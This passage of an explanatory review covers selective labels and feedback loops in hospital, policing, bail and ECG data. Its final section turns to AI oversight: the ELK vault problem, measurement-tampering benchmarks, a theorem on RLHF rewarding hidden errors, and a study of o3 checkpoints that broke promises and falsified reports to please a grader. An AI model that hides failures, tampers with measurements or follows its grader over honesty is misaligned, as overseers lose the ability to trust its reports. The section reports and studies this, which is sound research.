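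On weekend patients, the three models without pattern features lost between 0.011 and 0.015 when transferred. The model with test counts lost 0.016 and GRU-D lost 0.020, while the network with mask and time gaps gained 0.004. The best and worst results therefore both came from models that used the pattern. On weekday patients, where the larger test set makes the estimates more precise, the hourly resampled model gained 0.002, the same as DeepJoint, so a model that ignores irregular timing can evidently transfer just as well.

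The best support for the claim is the model that reads the sequence of results without mask or times, which lost 0.022 on weekday patients. But this model still receives part of the recording pattern. It takes one step for each round of tests, so the length of its input shows how often staff tested the patient. It may have transferred poorly because it relied on this remaining information rather than because the mask and times were removed.

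An earlier version of the study, *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2022), suggests the opposite. It used the same database, with 17 tests and a slightly different definition of the weekend. When predicting deaths within seven days, the score of the model given only the last results fell by 0.010 between weekend and weekday patients, and that of the hourly resampled model fell by 0.006. The model with test counts lost 0.036, and the model with mask and time gaps lost 0.033. The 2022 paper therefore concludes that changes in recording affect the last-results model less because it doesn't use the recording process. The version of DeepJoint with pattern inputs gained 0.004, so the evidence for DeepJoint is more consistent across the two versions of the study than the evidence against ignoring the pattern.

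Weekend patients were also sicker. In the 2025 data, 15.2% of them died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients, and their average results differed on most tests. Some of the transfer loss may therefore be unrelated to recording. The resamples also do not cover the variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as many of these differences.

The score after transfer is a better reason to keep the pattern than a small transfer loss, because a model that predicts poorly everywhere also loses little in transfer. DeepJoint had the highest transferred score in both directions, and the model with test counts also scored higher each time than all three models without pattern features. The margins at weekends are small compared with the uncertainty (about 0.02 for each score), but they suggest that the pattern keeps much of its value after a modest change in recording habits.

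### PRISM

Kim and colleagues also want to keep the recording pattern, but they try to protect the model by varying that pattern during training. Their two-stage method, PRISM, can be added to most network designs.

The first stage uses no labels. PRISM trains two encoders, networks that each turn a recording into a compact summary. The feature encoder receives a recording with some readings hidden, and a small decoder has to reconstruct the hidden values from the summary. Its loss is the average of

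(v̂ − v)²

over the hidden readings, where v is the true value and v̂ the reconstruction. The sampling encoder receives the full recording, and its decoder has to reconstruct the mask. Its loss is the average of

−[m·log m̂ + (1 − m)·log(1 − m̂)]

over all positions, where m is the mask and m̂ the decoder's estimated probability of a reading. PRISM adds the two losses and discards both decoders after this stage.

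In the second stage, a classifier receives both summaries and learns the labels. For each training example, PRISM makes four altered recordings by deleting random time steps and, on HAR-C, random sensor channels. It then trains only on the version with the highest loss. Suppose the classifier gives the correct activity a probability of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 on the four versions. The losses, −log p, are 0.11, 0.16, 0.22 and 1.61. Ordinary training on varied data would minimise their average of 0.53, whereas PRISM minimises the 1.61, so low losses on the other three versions can't offset it.

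These are the accuracies on HAR-C, the benchmark that changes which readings of a movement remain but not how many. The best of the twelve existing methods was MLDG, which rehearses shifts between groups of training data:

| Pattern in the test data | Ordinary training | MLDG | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in training | 79.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Evenly spaced | 81.0% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Channels at different times | 68.9% | 75.4% | 82.8% |
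| Channels at unequal rates (fixed) | 54.1% | 58.9% | 74.9% |
| Channels at unequal rates (random) | 54.5% | 56.5% | 74.7% |
| Readings concentrated early | 67.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Readings concentrated late | 61.1% | 71.2% | 79.2% |
| Readings concentrated in the middle | 65.1% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Average | 66.47% | 72.70% | 80.57% |

PRISM and MLDG performed about equally on the training pattern, so PRISM's advantage comes from holding up better when the pattern changes. But the advantage is largest, at 16 and 18 percentage points, when channels have unequal rates, and deleting random channels during training produces similar recordings. Kim and colleagues say they didn't design the deletions to imitate any particular test, and they list the choice of deletions as a limitation, since nobody knows in advance how recording habits will change.

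Results with other networks also suggest that the match matters. With mTAND, PRISM had the best average, but another method, ManyDG, scored higher on five of the eight patterns. PRISM did best on the three where the channels differ from one another. PRISM was again trained with missing channels for a test on a separate activity dataset, where some sensors were missing entirely. It was no better than ordinary training when 10% of sensors were missing (both about 85.5%) but far better when half were (82.0% against 50.3%).

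To predict deaths in eICU, Kim and colleagues trained on three US regions and tested on the fourth. PRISM's average AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.797 for ordinary training and 0.803 for the next-best method, and it came first in all four regions. The paper doesn't report how the methods compare within the training regions, so PRISM may simply predict death better everywhere. On HAR-C, it beat ordinary training by four points even when the recording pattern didn't change.

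### Which parts of PRISM matter

Kim and colleagues built PRISM up from ordinary training one part at a time:

| Training | HAR-C, average accuracy | HAR-C, worst pattern | eICU, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 54.1% | 0.797 |
| With two pretrained encoders | 72.0% | 56.3% | 0.819 |
| With varied recordings as well | 79.6% | 73.9% | 0.822 |
| With the worst of four instead of the average (PRISM) | 80.6% | 74.7% | 0.825 |

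On HAR-C, training on varied recordings produced just over half of the average gain and most of the gain on the worst pattern. Concentrating on the worst version added one point. In eICU, however, nearly 80% of the gain came from pretraining, before the labelled stage introduced varied recordings. Removing the task of reconstructing hidden values lowered the AUROC there by 0.017, while removing the task of reconstructing the mask lowered it by 0.005. PRISM's success on hospital data is therefore weak evidence that varying the recording pattern is the right remedy for hospitals.

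The ablations lack a useful comparison with ordinary training on varied recordings without pretraining. This method would be much simpler than PRISM and might achieve most of the improvement on HAR-C.

The results also don't establish that the model needs a separate summary of the pattern. Without the sampling encoder, PRISM lost only half a point on HAR-C and 0.002 of AUROC in eICU. More surprisingly, accuracy on HAR-C was still 79.4% with the sampling encoder alone, although after pretraining this encoder contained almost no information about the sensor values. The pattern is useless for recognising activities in this test, so the encoder must have learned to use the values when it was trained with labels. Such training can evidently change the division of labour set up in the first stage.

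### Why the shortcut survives

When Kim and colleagues gave each activity its own recording pattern in 90% of cases, PRISM did better than ordinary training but didn't stop following the pattern:

| Recording pattern in the test | Ordinary training | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the true activity | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| Neutral | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Belongs to another activity | 42.6% | 49.1% |

PRISM does about 16 points worse with a misleading pattern than with a neutral one, and ordinary training does about 15 points worse. PRISM's mask-following rate is also close to that of ordinary training. Kim and colleagues interpret this as better use of the values rather than less use of the pattern, which seems right. PRISM makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

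A likely reason is that PRISM only deletes readings. If the readings of one activity come mostly from the end of the recording, they still do after a random half of them is deleted. All four versions then contain this timing cue, so choosing the worst of them can't train the network to rely less on it.

The invented ward shows when deleting retests during training would work. Staff retest 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients and 180 of the other 900. Suppose training includes every retested patient twice, once with the retest and once with it deleted, and averages the two losses. The model still learns a risk of 31% for patients with a visible retest, because their rate of deterioration hasn't changed. For patients without one, it learns 60/870 ≈ 6.9%. This prepares the model for a staff shortage that halves the number of retests. But if staff retest everyone, the model still gives all 1,000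 patients a risk of 31%, although only 10% deteriorate.

Training on the worse of the two versions, by contrast, amounts to discarding the pattern in this case. The worse version is the one with the lower predicted risk for a deteriorating patient, and the one with the higher predicted risk for a healthy patient. Any gap between the two predictions therefore adds to the loss, which is lowest when the model predicts 10% with or without a retest. The model no longer fails when staff retest everyone, but its predictions also no longer use any information from the retests.

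In eICU, PRISM deletes at most a fifth of the hours in the labelled stage and never a whole variable, so it rarely hides the fact that staff monitored a patient closely. *MIRRAMS* (2025), which deals with data in tables, also adds gaps during training and sets conditions that encourage the model to extract the same information whatever is missing. It reports better results than earlier methods under several kinds of change in which values are missing. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) also reports better results than earlier methods, using a different method designed for unknown changes. But training data with added gaps still includes no results from tests that nobody ordered, and the model will receive such results when a hospital starts testing more widely.

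### Why general-purpose methods helped little

The twelve competing methods come from domain generalisation, which tries to make models work in settings absent from their training data. Several compare groups of training data, called environments, and favour rules that work equally well in all of them. Others make the network's summaries similar across environments.

These methods can reject a rule only if it behaves differently somewhere in the training data. For example, suppose two hospitals both retest 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of the others. In both, 31% of retested patients deteriorate, so the retest rule looks stable. A third hospital that retests everyone, and where 10% of retested patients deteriorate, would show that the rule is unreliable. The shortcut experiment had no such exception among its training environments, and every training recording in the main HAR-C experiment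 had the random pattern.

That explanation doesn't cover eICU, where recording differs between hospitals but the best competing method gained only 0.005 over ordinary training. Each region pools many hospitals, so differences in recording habits may partly average out. But Jeanselme and colleagues cite one study in which several such methods also failed to improve predictions across individual eICU hospitals, and another that found the same across years in MIMIC. Perhaps these methods also suppress real differences between patients. Two of them, DANN and MMD, which align summaries across regions, did worse than ordinary training.

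Varied data may be more useful than a special objective, as Pike's comparison of models trained on one hospital and on many suggests.

### How likely must a change be?

On the invented ward, we can calculate how likely a change in habits would have to be before ignoring the retests became the better choice. A model that ignores retests gives everyone a 10% risk and has a log loss of 0.325 whatever the staff do. The retest rule has a log loss of 0.252 while habits last and 0.449 if staff retest everyone. Its expected loss is lower unless the probability of that change exceeds

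(0.325 − 0.252) / (0.449 − 0.252) ≈ 37%

A shortage that halves the retests raises the rule's loss only to 0.319, slightly below the loss from ignoring retests. So on a ward with fairly stable routines, using the pattern is a reasonable default for purposes such as planning beds. The calculation doesn't apply to a model meant to find overlooked patients, because the retest rule fails at that even if routines never change.

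Monitoring the retest rate also helps, because a jump from 26% to 100% is visible within a day, long before outcomes are known. A hospital that keeps both models can then switch to the one that doesn't use retests. It could also use new records that don't yet have outcomes to adapt the model that relies on retests, as Zhou and colleagues propose, although their corrections worsened performance in a transfer between two real hospitals.

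However, counting the tests won't reveal every change. If staff still retest 260 patients but choose them at random, the retest rate stays at 26% while the rule's log loss rises to 0.402. The hospital would notice only by comparing predictions with what happened to the patients.

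## What happens when outcomes are known only where people looked?

A hospital can compare predictions with outcomes because it eventually learns which patients died, including those whom nobody retested. Other outcomes enter the record only if somebody looks for them. Police learn of a drug sale when an officer sees it, and a tax authority learns of undeclared income when it audits the return. If there are no false records, a model trained on such data estimates

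P(recorded) = P(occurred) × P(recorded | occurred)

and the records alone can't separate the two factors. If 2% of dentists cheat on their taxes and auditors catch half of them, the recorded rate is 1%. It is also 1% if 10% of builders cheat and auditors catch a tenth.

Where people look can also depend on earlier records. Suppose two districts have equal crime but start with 51 and 49 recorded incidents. Each day, a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds one more, though it would also have found one in the other district. After 100 days, the records stand at 151 and 49, so a difference that could easily have been chance has grown to a ratio of about three to one.

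Testing a model on these records wouldn't reveal the error. Suppose a model learns from the first 50 days to predict that the next incident will be in the first district. Its predictions match the records on all of the remaining 50 days, because the patrol never goes anywhere else.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Measuring how far police records differ from crime requires data that don't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey that asks a representative sample of people about drug use. They combined it with a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate the number of drug users in each part of the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

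Lum and Isaac then gave the police's drug-crime records to an algorithm that the software company PredPol had published. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The predicted rate in area r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents on record there, θ is the average number of aftershocks per incident and ω determines how fast their effect fades. The formula contains nothing about how many officers were present to record those incidents. Over a simulated 2011, the algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

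That result requires no feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police. Its predictions for those places then kept rising further above its predictions for the rest of the city. They assumed the 20% increase, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime but doesn't measure how much more they find.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. National survey answers may not fit Oakland. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's own summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, mentions the assumption that drug users commit drug crimes where they live. Street dealing could be concentrated even if drug use is not, which might explain part of a 200-fold difference, though probably not most of it. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not examine predictions that PredPol had supplied to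 a police force.

Critics questioned whether drug crime was a fair test of this algorithm. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, replies that he and Lum chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. He adds that a PredPol lobbyist, in emails with the San Francisco police, had listed drug crime among the company's predictions.

### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn. Each recorded incident is a ball, red for district A and black for district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the district of that colour. The probability of finding an incident is λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B. If the officer finds one, they add a ball of the same colour.

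If the two crime rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 51 and 49, the share will usually end up between 46% and 56%. Patrolling in proportion to the records therefore does much less damage here than always patrolling the district with more records.

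If the rates differ, so that an officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100%, but this can take an extremely long time. A's records grow only as the 10/11 power of B's, so if they start with equal numbers, B needs 2¹¹ = 2,048 times its original records before A has half as many as B. Starting from 50 records each, a single officer would take nearly 4,000 years to reach that point.

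Larger differences in crime speed this up, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The first area should get 56.7% of patrols in proportion to its crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all of them.

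Their correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, then 90% of discoveries will come from A even when crime is equal, so the police should drop 90% of A's discoveries and 10% of B's. With x as the share of patrols going to A, the daily chances of adding a record are

- for A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the records accumulate in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B. The correction follows the same idea as inverse-intensity weighting, but discards records instead of giving them small weights. The police can apply it without changing the software, by filtering the records they feed in. In simulated years of PredPol forecasts, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio.

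The correction assumes that each district always has some chance of a visit. In the opening example x is 1, so the police would discard every new record and learn nothing about the second district. The correction also assumes that officers discover incidents in proportion to the true crime rate. If they search people twice as readily in A, the corrected records will show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if this second assumption is false.

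### When victims make the report

Burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so forecasts based on their reports should depend less on where police patrol than forecasts of drug crime do. Most reported crimes, around 80%, are reported by victims and witnesses, and about 6% by police on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

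The urn model supports this reply up to a point. Suppose residents of the two Oakland areas report crime at its true rate, and the model gives their reports the same weight as patrol discoveries. Solving Ensign and colleagues' equation for this case gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct 56.7% and far from the 100% that results from discoveries alone. But in their simulation of PredPol itself, forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many reported incidents were included.

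In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 2019 crime records from all of Baltimore over 300 simulated days. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and in half of the scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes. Patrols became more concentrated over time even in an example with residents' reports. This also happened with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where recent crimes cluster. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias grew faster.

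In some scenarios the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of the loop can differ between cities. The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the complete list of crimes, so it can't detect bias that was already in them. It also uses the same 40% reporting rate everywhere.

In practice, reporting rates differ between places, which can distort forecasts even without patrols. Suppose crime is equal in the two districts, but residents report one incident a day in the first and one every two days in the second. After 100 days the records stand at 151 and 99. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Akpinar and others that tested this with synthetic crime data for Bogotá. Its models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

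Policing can also affect whether victims report crimes. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. A feedback loop through this effect alone would be weak. Police conduct may matter more. Another study Isaac cites estimated that Milwaukee's police received 22,200 fewer emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after officers beat Frank Jude. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) also cites evidence that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate.

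The reply is mostly right about patrols, but victims' reports are still not a neutral measure of crime. Ensign and colleagues' filter can't correct for bias in those reports because it applies only to what officers discover. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. This can show where to investigate, but according to the paper, an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

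### Judges who disagree

Sometimes the decision that a model is supposed to improve also determines which outcomes anyone can see. For example, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, and the court learns whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge says yes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.

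In an invented example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear. To compare a model with the strict judge, contraction takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 that the model considers riskiest. If 100 of those 200 failed to appear, 80 failures remain among the other 700, compared with the strict judge's 105. The model has done better at the same release rate, and the calculation uses only outcomes that the court observed.

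Random assignment is essential, because otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier cases. The method also can't evaluate a policy that releases more than 900 people, or one that releases any of the 100 people the lenient judge detained. When decision-makers agree on a case, there are no differences between them to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests adding such cases to the training data as if the shared decision had been correct. That is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise, but it would also teach the model any mistake that all the judges make.

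Differences between judges can also help estimate how all defendants would behave if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* imagines a judge who releases nearly everyone. If cases are assigned randomly, the misconduct rate among the defendants this judge releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. Real judges aren't that lenient, so one has to extrapolate from their rates. In the invented court, the failure rate is 15% for the judge who releases 70% of defendants and 20% for the one who releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 22.5% at full release, although the true relationship may not be linear.

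Without such an assumption, the lenient judge's cases show only that between 180 and 280 of the 1,000 defendants would fail to appear if all were released. The upper limit applies if all 100 detained defendants would have failed to appear. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar limits for comparing the fairness and accuracy of algorithms when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Exact answers require assuming that recorded information accounts for who gets released, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release.

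The problem gets worse when a model learns from the results of its own decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on these cases pushes the model's parameter to its highest permitted value, because the data contain no bad outcomes.

### Heart tests that reverse the ranking

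A model trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) explains how this could happen with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are visible on an ECG. Others, such as unstable angina, can leave it normal, and doctors then test the patient because of symptoms that the ECG doesn't show.

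Suppose 5% of all patients have the invisible form, whatever their ECG. Another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG have the visible form. Doctors test 90% of everyone with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they test 90% of patients with the invisible form, because of their symptoms, but only 5% of the others. Among patients with a normal ECG, the share who are ill is then

- if tested: 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%
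- if untested: 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

Among patients with an abnormal ECG, the share is 35% in both groups. A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that those with normal ECGs are more often ill. When applied to untested patients, it ranks the healthiest group as the most likely to be ill.

Schubert and colleagues looked for this reversal in emergency patients at an American hospital. They trained three models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow. The researchers also trained models for specific diagnoses on patients from Chongqing in China, all of whom had undergone an invasive test. These are the AUROCs at the American hospital:

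| Trained to predict | Revascularisation, catheterised patients | Major cardiac event within 30 days, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the two columns cover different outcomes as well as different patients. Doctors may avoid revascularisation in frail people, who are more likely to die. A model that had learned this would rank patients who died below those who survived, even among tested patients. The hospital's data include cardiac events for catheterised patients, so the researchers could check this by evaluating the same models on the same outcome in both groups.

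The unstable-angina result also has a simpler explanation. In the Chongqing data, the patients without unstable angina include those with heart attacks, so a model can distinguish the groups partly by the absence of heart-attack signs on the ECG. Such a model would give low scores to people in danger even if hidden symptoms had not influenced who was tested.

In the researchers' simulations, weighting patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chances, which also depend on information hidden from the model, did prevent it. Hospitals rarely have that information, so Schubert and colleagues recommend training models on conditions that the ECG can show and evaluating them on untested patients.

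### Checking some cases at random

Random checks provide outcomes for cases that nobody suspected. The health survey served this purpose in Oakland because its questions about drugs went to people whether or not they had ever met a police officer. For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service has audited some randomly chosen tax returns in addition to those that look suspicious.

Suppose a tax authority can do 1,000 audits and uses 800 on suspicious returns and 200 on random ones. It finds errors in 320 of the suspicious returns (40%) and 10 of the random ones (5%). Only the random audits give an unbiased estimate of the error rate for all taxpayers, though with 200 audits the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The random audits also check returns that the authority's model rated as safe. If 6 of the 10 errors are in those returns, the model probably misses many errors that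 audits of suspicious returns would never reveal.

Random checks help only if the analyst analyzes them separately or weights them. In the two-district example, suppose the patrol chooses its district by a coin toss on 10 of the 100 days. It then visits the second district five times on average, and the records end at 146 and 54, which still looks like a large difference in crime. But on the random days alone, the patrol finds one incident per visit in both districts.

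Random selection corrects for bias in who gets checked, but the check itself can still miss things. A random audit, like a targeted one, will miss cash payments to builders that leave no trace. Some people also conceal drug use from health surveys, although Lum and Isaac argue that they have more reason to hide it from the police.

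## Do AI systems trained on human oversight learn what is true or what the overseer sees?

Unlike a model that only predicts which tax returns contain errors, an AI system that carries out tasks and learns from scores can affect what its evaluators find, for example through the files it edits and the reports it writes. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers or actions, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training steers the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

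RLHF data, like hospital data, depend on what people observe. But a hospital model receives the pattern of retests as an input, which it could in principle ignore. In RLHF, what evaluators can see determines the reward, so it shapes what the system learns even if the inputs contain no information about evaluators.

### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others would let a thief take it while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that misleading video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera no longer shows the room. The problem is to train a "reporter",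 an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious training data are situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters fit such data:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the room into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that as the answer.

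Wherever people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ when the video would fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

Labelling errors give the human simulator an advantage in training. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong because of a misleading camera angle. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator misses those 100. Better labelling can shrink this advantage, but even with perfect labels the two would only fit the data equally well.

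More cameras might help in practice, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool every camera. People would also be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the actions and the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among situations a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more truthful.

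These worst-case arguments show that cases people can judge don't separate the two reporters, but they don't show which one a real network would learn. Direct translation could be easier because the predictor has already done most of the inference. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, imitating a person could be easier. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses probes to find patterns inside language models that indicate the truth even when the models' output is false.

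### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault problem into four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and the true outcome, which the detection methods never see in training. The measurements are always right in an easy "trusted" part of the data, but in the harder "untrusted" part they can all be positive even though the outcome didn't occur. The researchers call these cases fake positives and use AUROC to score how well each method distinguishes them from real positives.

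| Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is an object still in a list after some code has run? | Three checks on the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Will the AI system in a story reach its profit target? | Findings of an auditor's three inquiries | Three methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a rewritten version | Two methods beat the baselines |
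| Is a program correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | The baselines did better than most of the new methods |

For the stories, a probe trained on the trusted examples tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Training on easy cases and relying on the result to generalize can therefore be worse than guessing.

The method that worked best on the stories and the rewritten texts used contradictions between measurements. An attempt to fool three sensors may fool only one or two of them, and the disagreement suggests that something is wrong. A probe trained to recognise such cases can flag similar examples in which all the measurements are positive. The method requires failed attempts that leave clear traces, which the program-correctness data lack.

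The benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the discrepancies themselves instead of training a system that tampered with measurements. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the supposed truth. Roger and colleagues consider the list dataset the least realistic of the four, and it produced some of their best results. The program correctness dataset is closest to a problem developers face, and on it none of the methods came near the performance of a model trained on the true outcomes.

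### When the best-looking behaviour isn't the best

The benchmarks assume that tampering occurs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show mathematically how ordinary RLHF can reward it. In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install a second program. With one choice of parameters, the attempt succeeds half the time. The driver alone is worth 1 point, both programs are worth 11, and a failed attempt brings the total down to −4. The agent can also hide any error message, which lowers the total for a failure to −5.

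The evaluator sees only a log. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. If the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely, the log's expected value to the evaluator is (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors visible, apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
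| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects for hiding errors because it looks better to the evaluator, even though it is worse. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe that the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

The general result rests on a simple identity. If J is the true average value of some behaviour, its apparent average value is

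J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. In the example, 4.5 = 3.0 + 1.5 − 0. Compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best, and suppose they differ in both true and apparent value. The first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues call the combination of more overestimation and a higher apparent value *deceptive inflation*. The combination of less underestimation and a lower true value is *overjustification*. Their theorem says that at least one of them must occur, provided that a given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

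A more suspicious evaluator isn't a general solution, because suspicion can lead to overjustification. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with nothing after the driver conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but to the evaluator stopping appears to be worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An attempt with visible errors is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation with errors visible, even though stopping is better, because this shows the evaluator that it isn't hiding a failure.

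One could instead tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator sees and believes, much as statisticians model the visits to a clinic. That can still leave the values undetermined. In the example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, values of 11 and 11 would produce the same feedback as values of 1 and 21. A learner that learned values of 1 for visible errors and 21 for hidden ones would keep hiding errors. In four small experiments with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

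The evaluator has a problem like that of a model used on a ward whose testing habits have changed. How to interpret a log that shows no errors depends on how often the agent hides them, and training changes that. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no error on average, but real evaluators don't have that knowledge. The theorem describes the optimum with unlimited comparisons from one idealised evaluator, so it doesn't show how wrong real evaluators are in practice.

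### Does a trained model follow its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published some evidence from a real training run in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's model o3 from a run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts. The researchers call a model's tendency to do whatever the grader rewards *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

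To separate the two, they changed what the model treated as true about the grader. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy received documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then got a programming task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They broke it at these rates:

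| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is a conflict test like the ones for recording patterns, with the grader's supposed preference in place of the mask. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same contrast between the checkpoints.

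In the pilot experiments, when documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to please the user, so the documents had to give the parties conflicting preferences.

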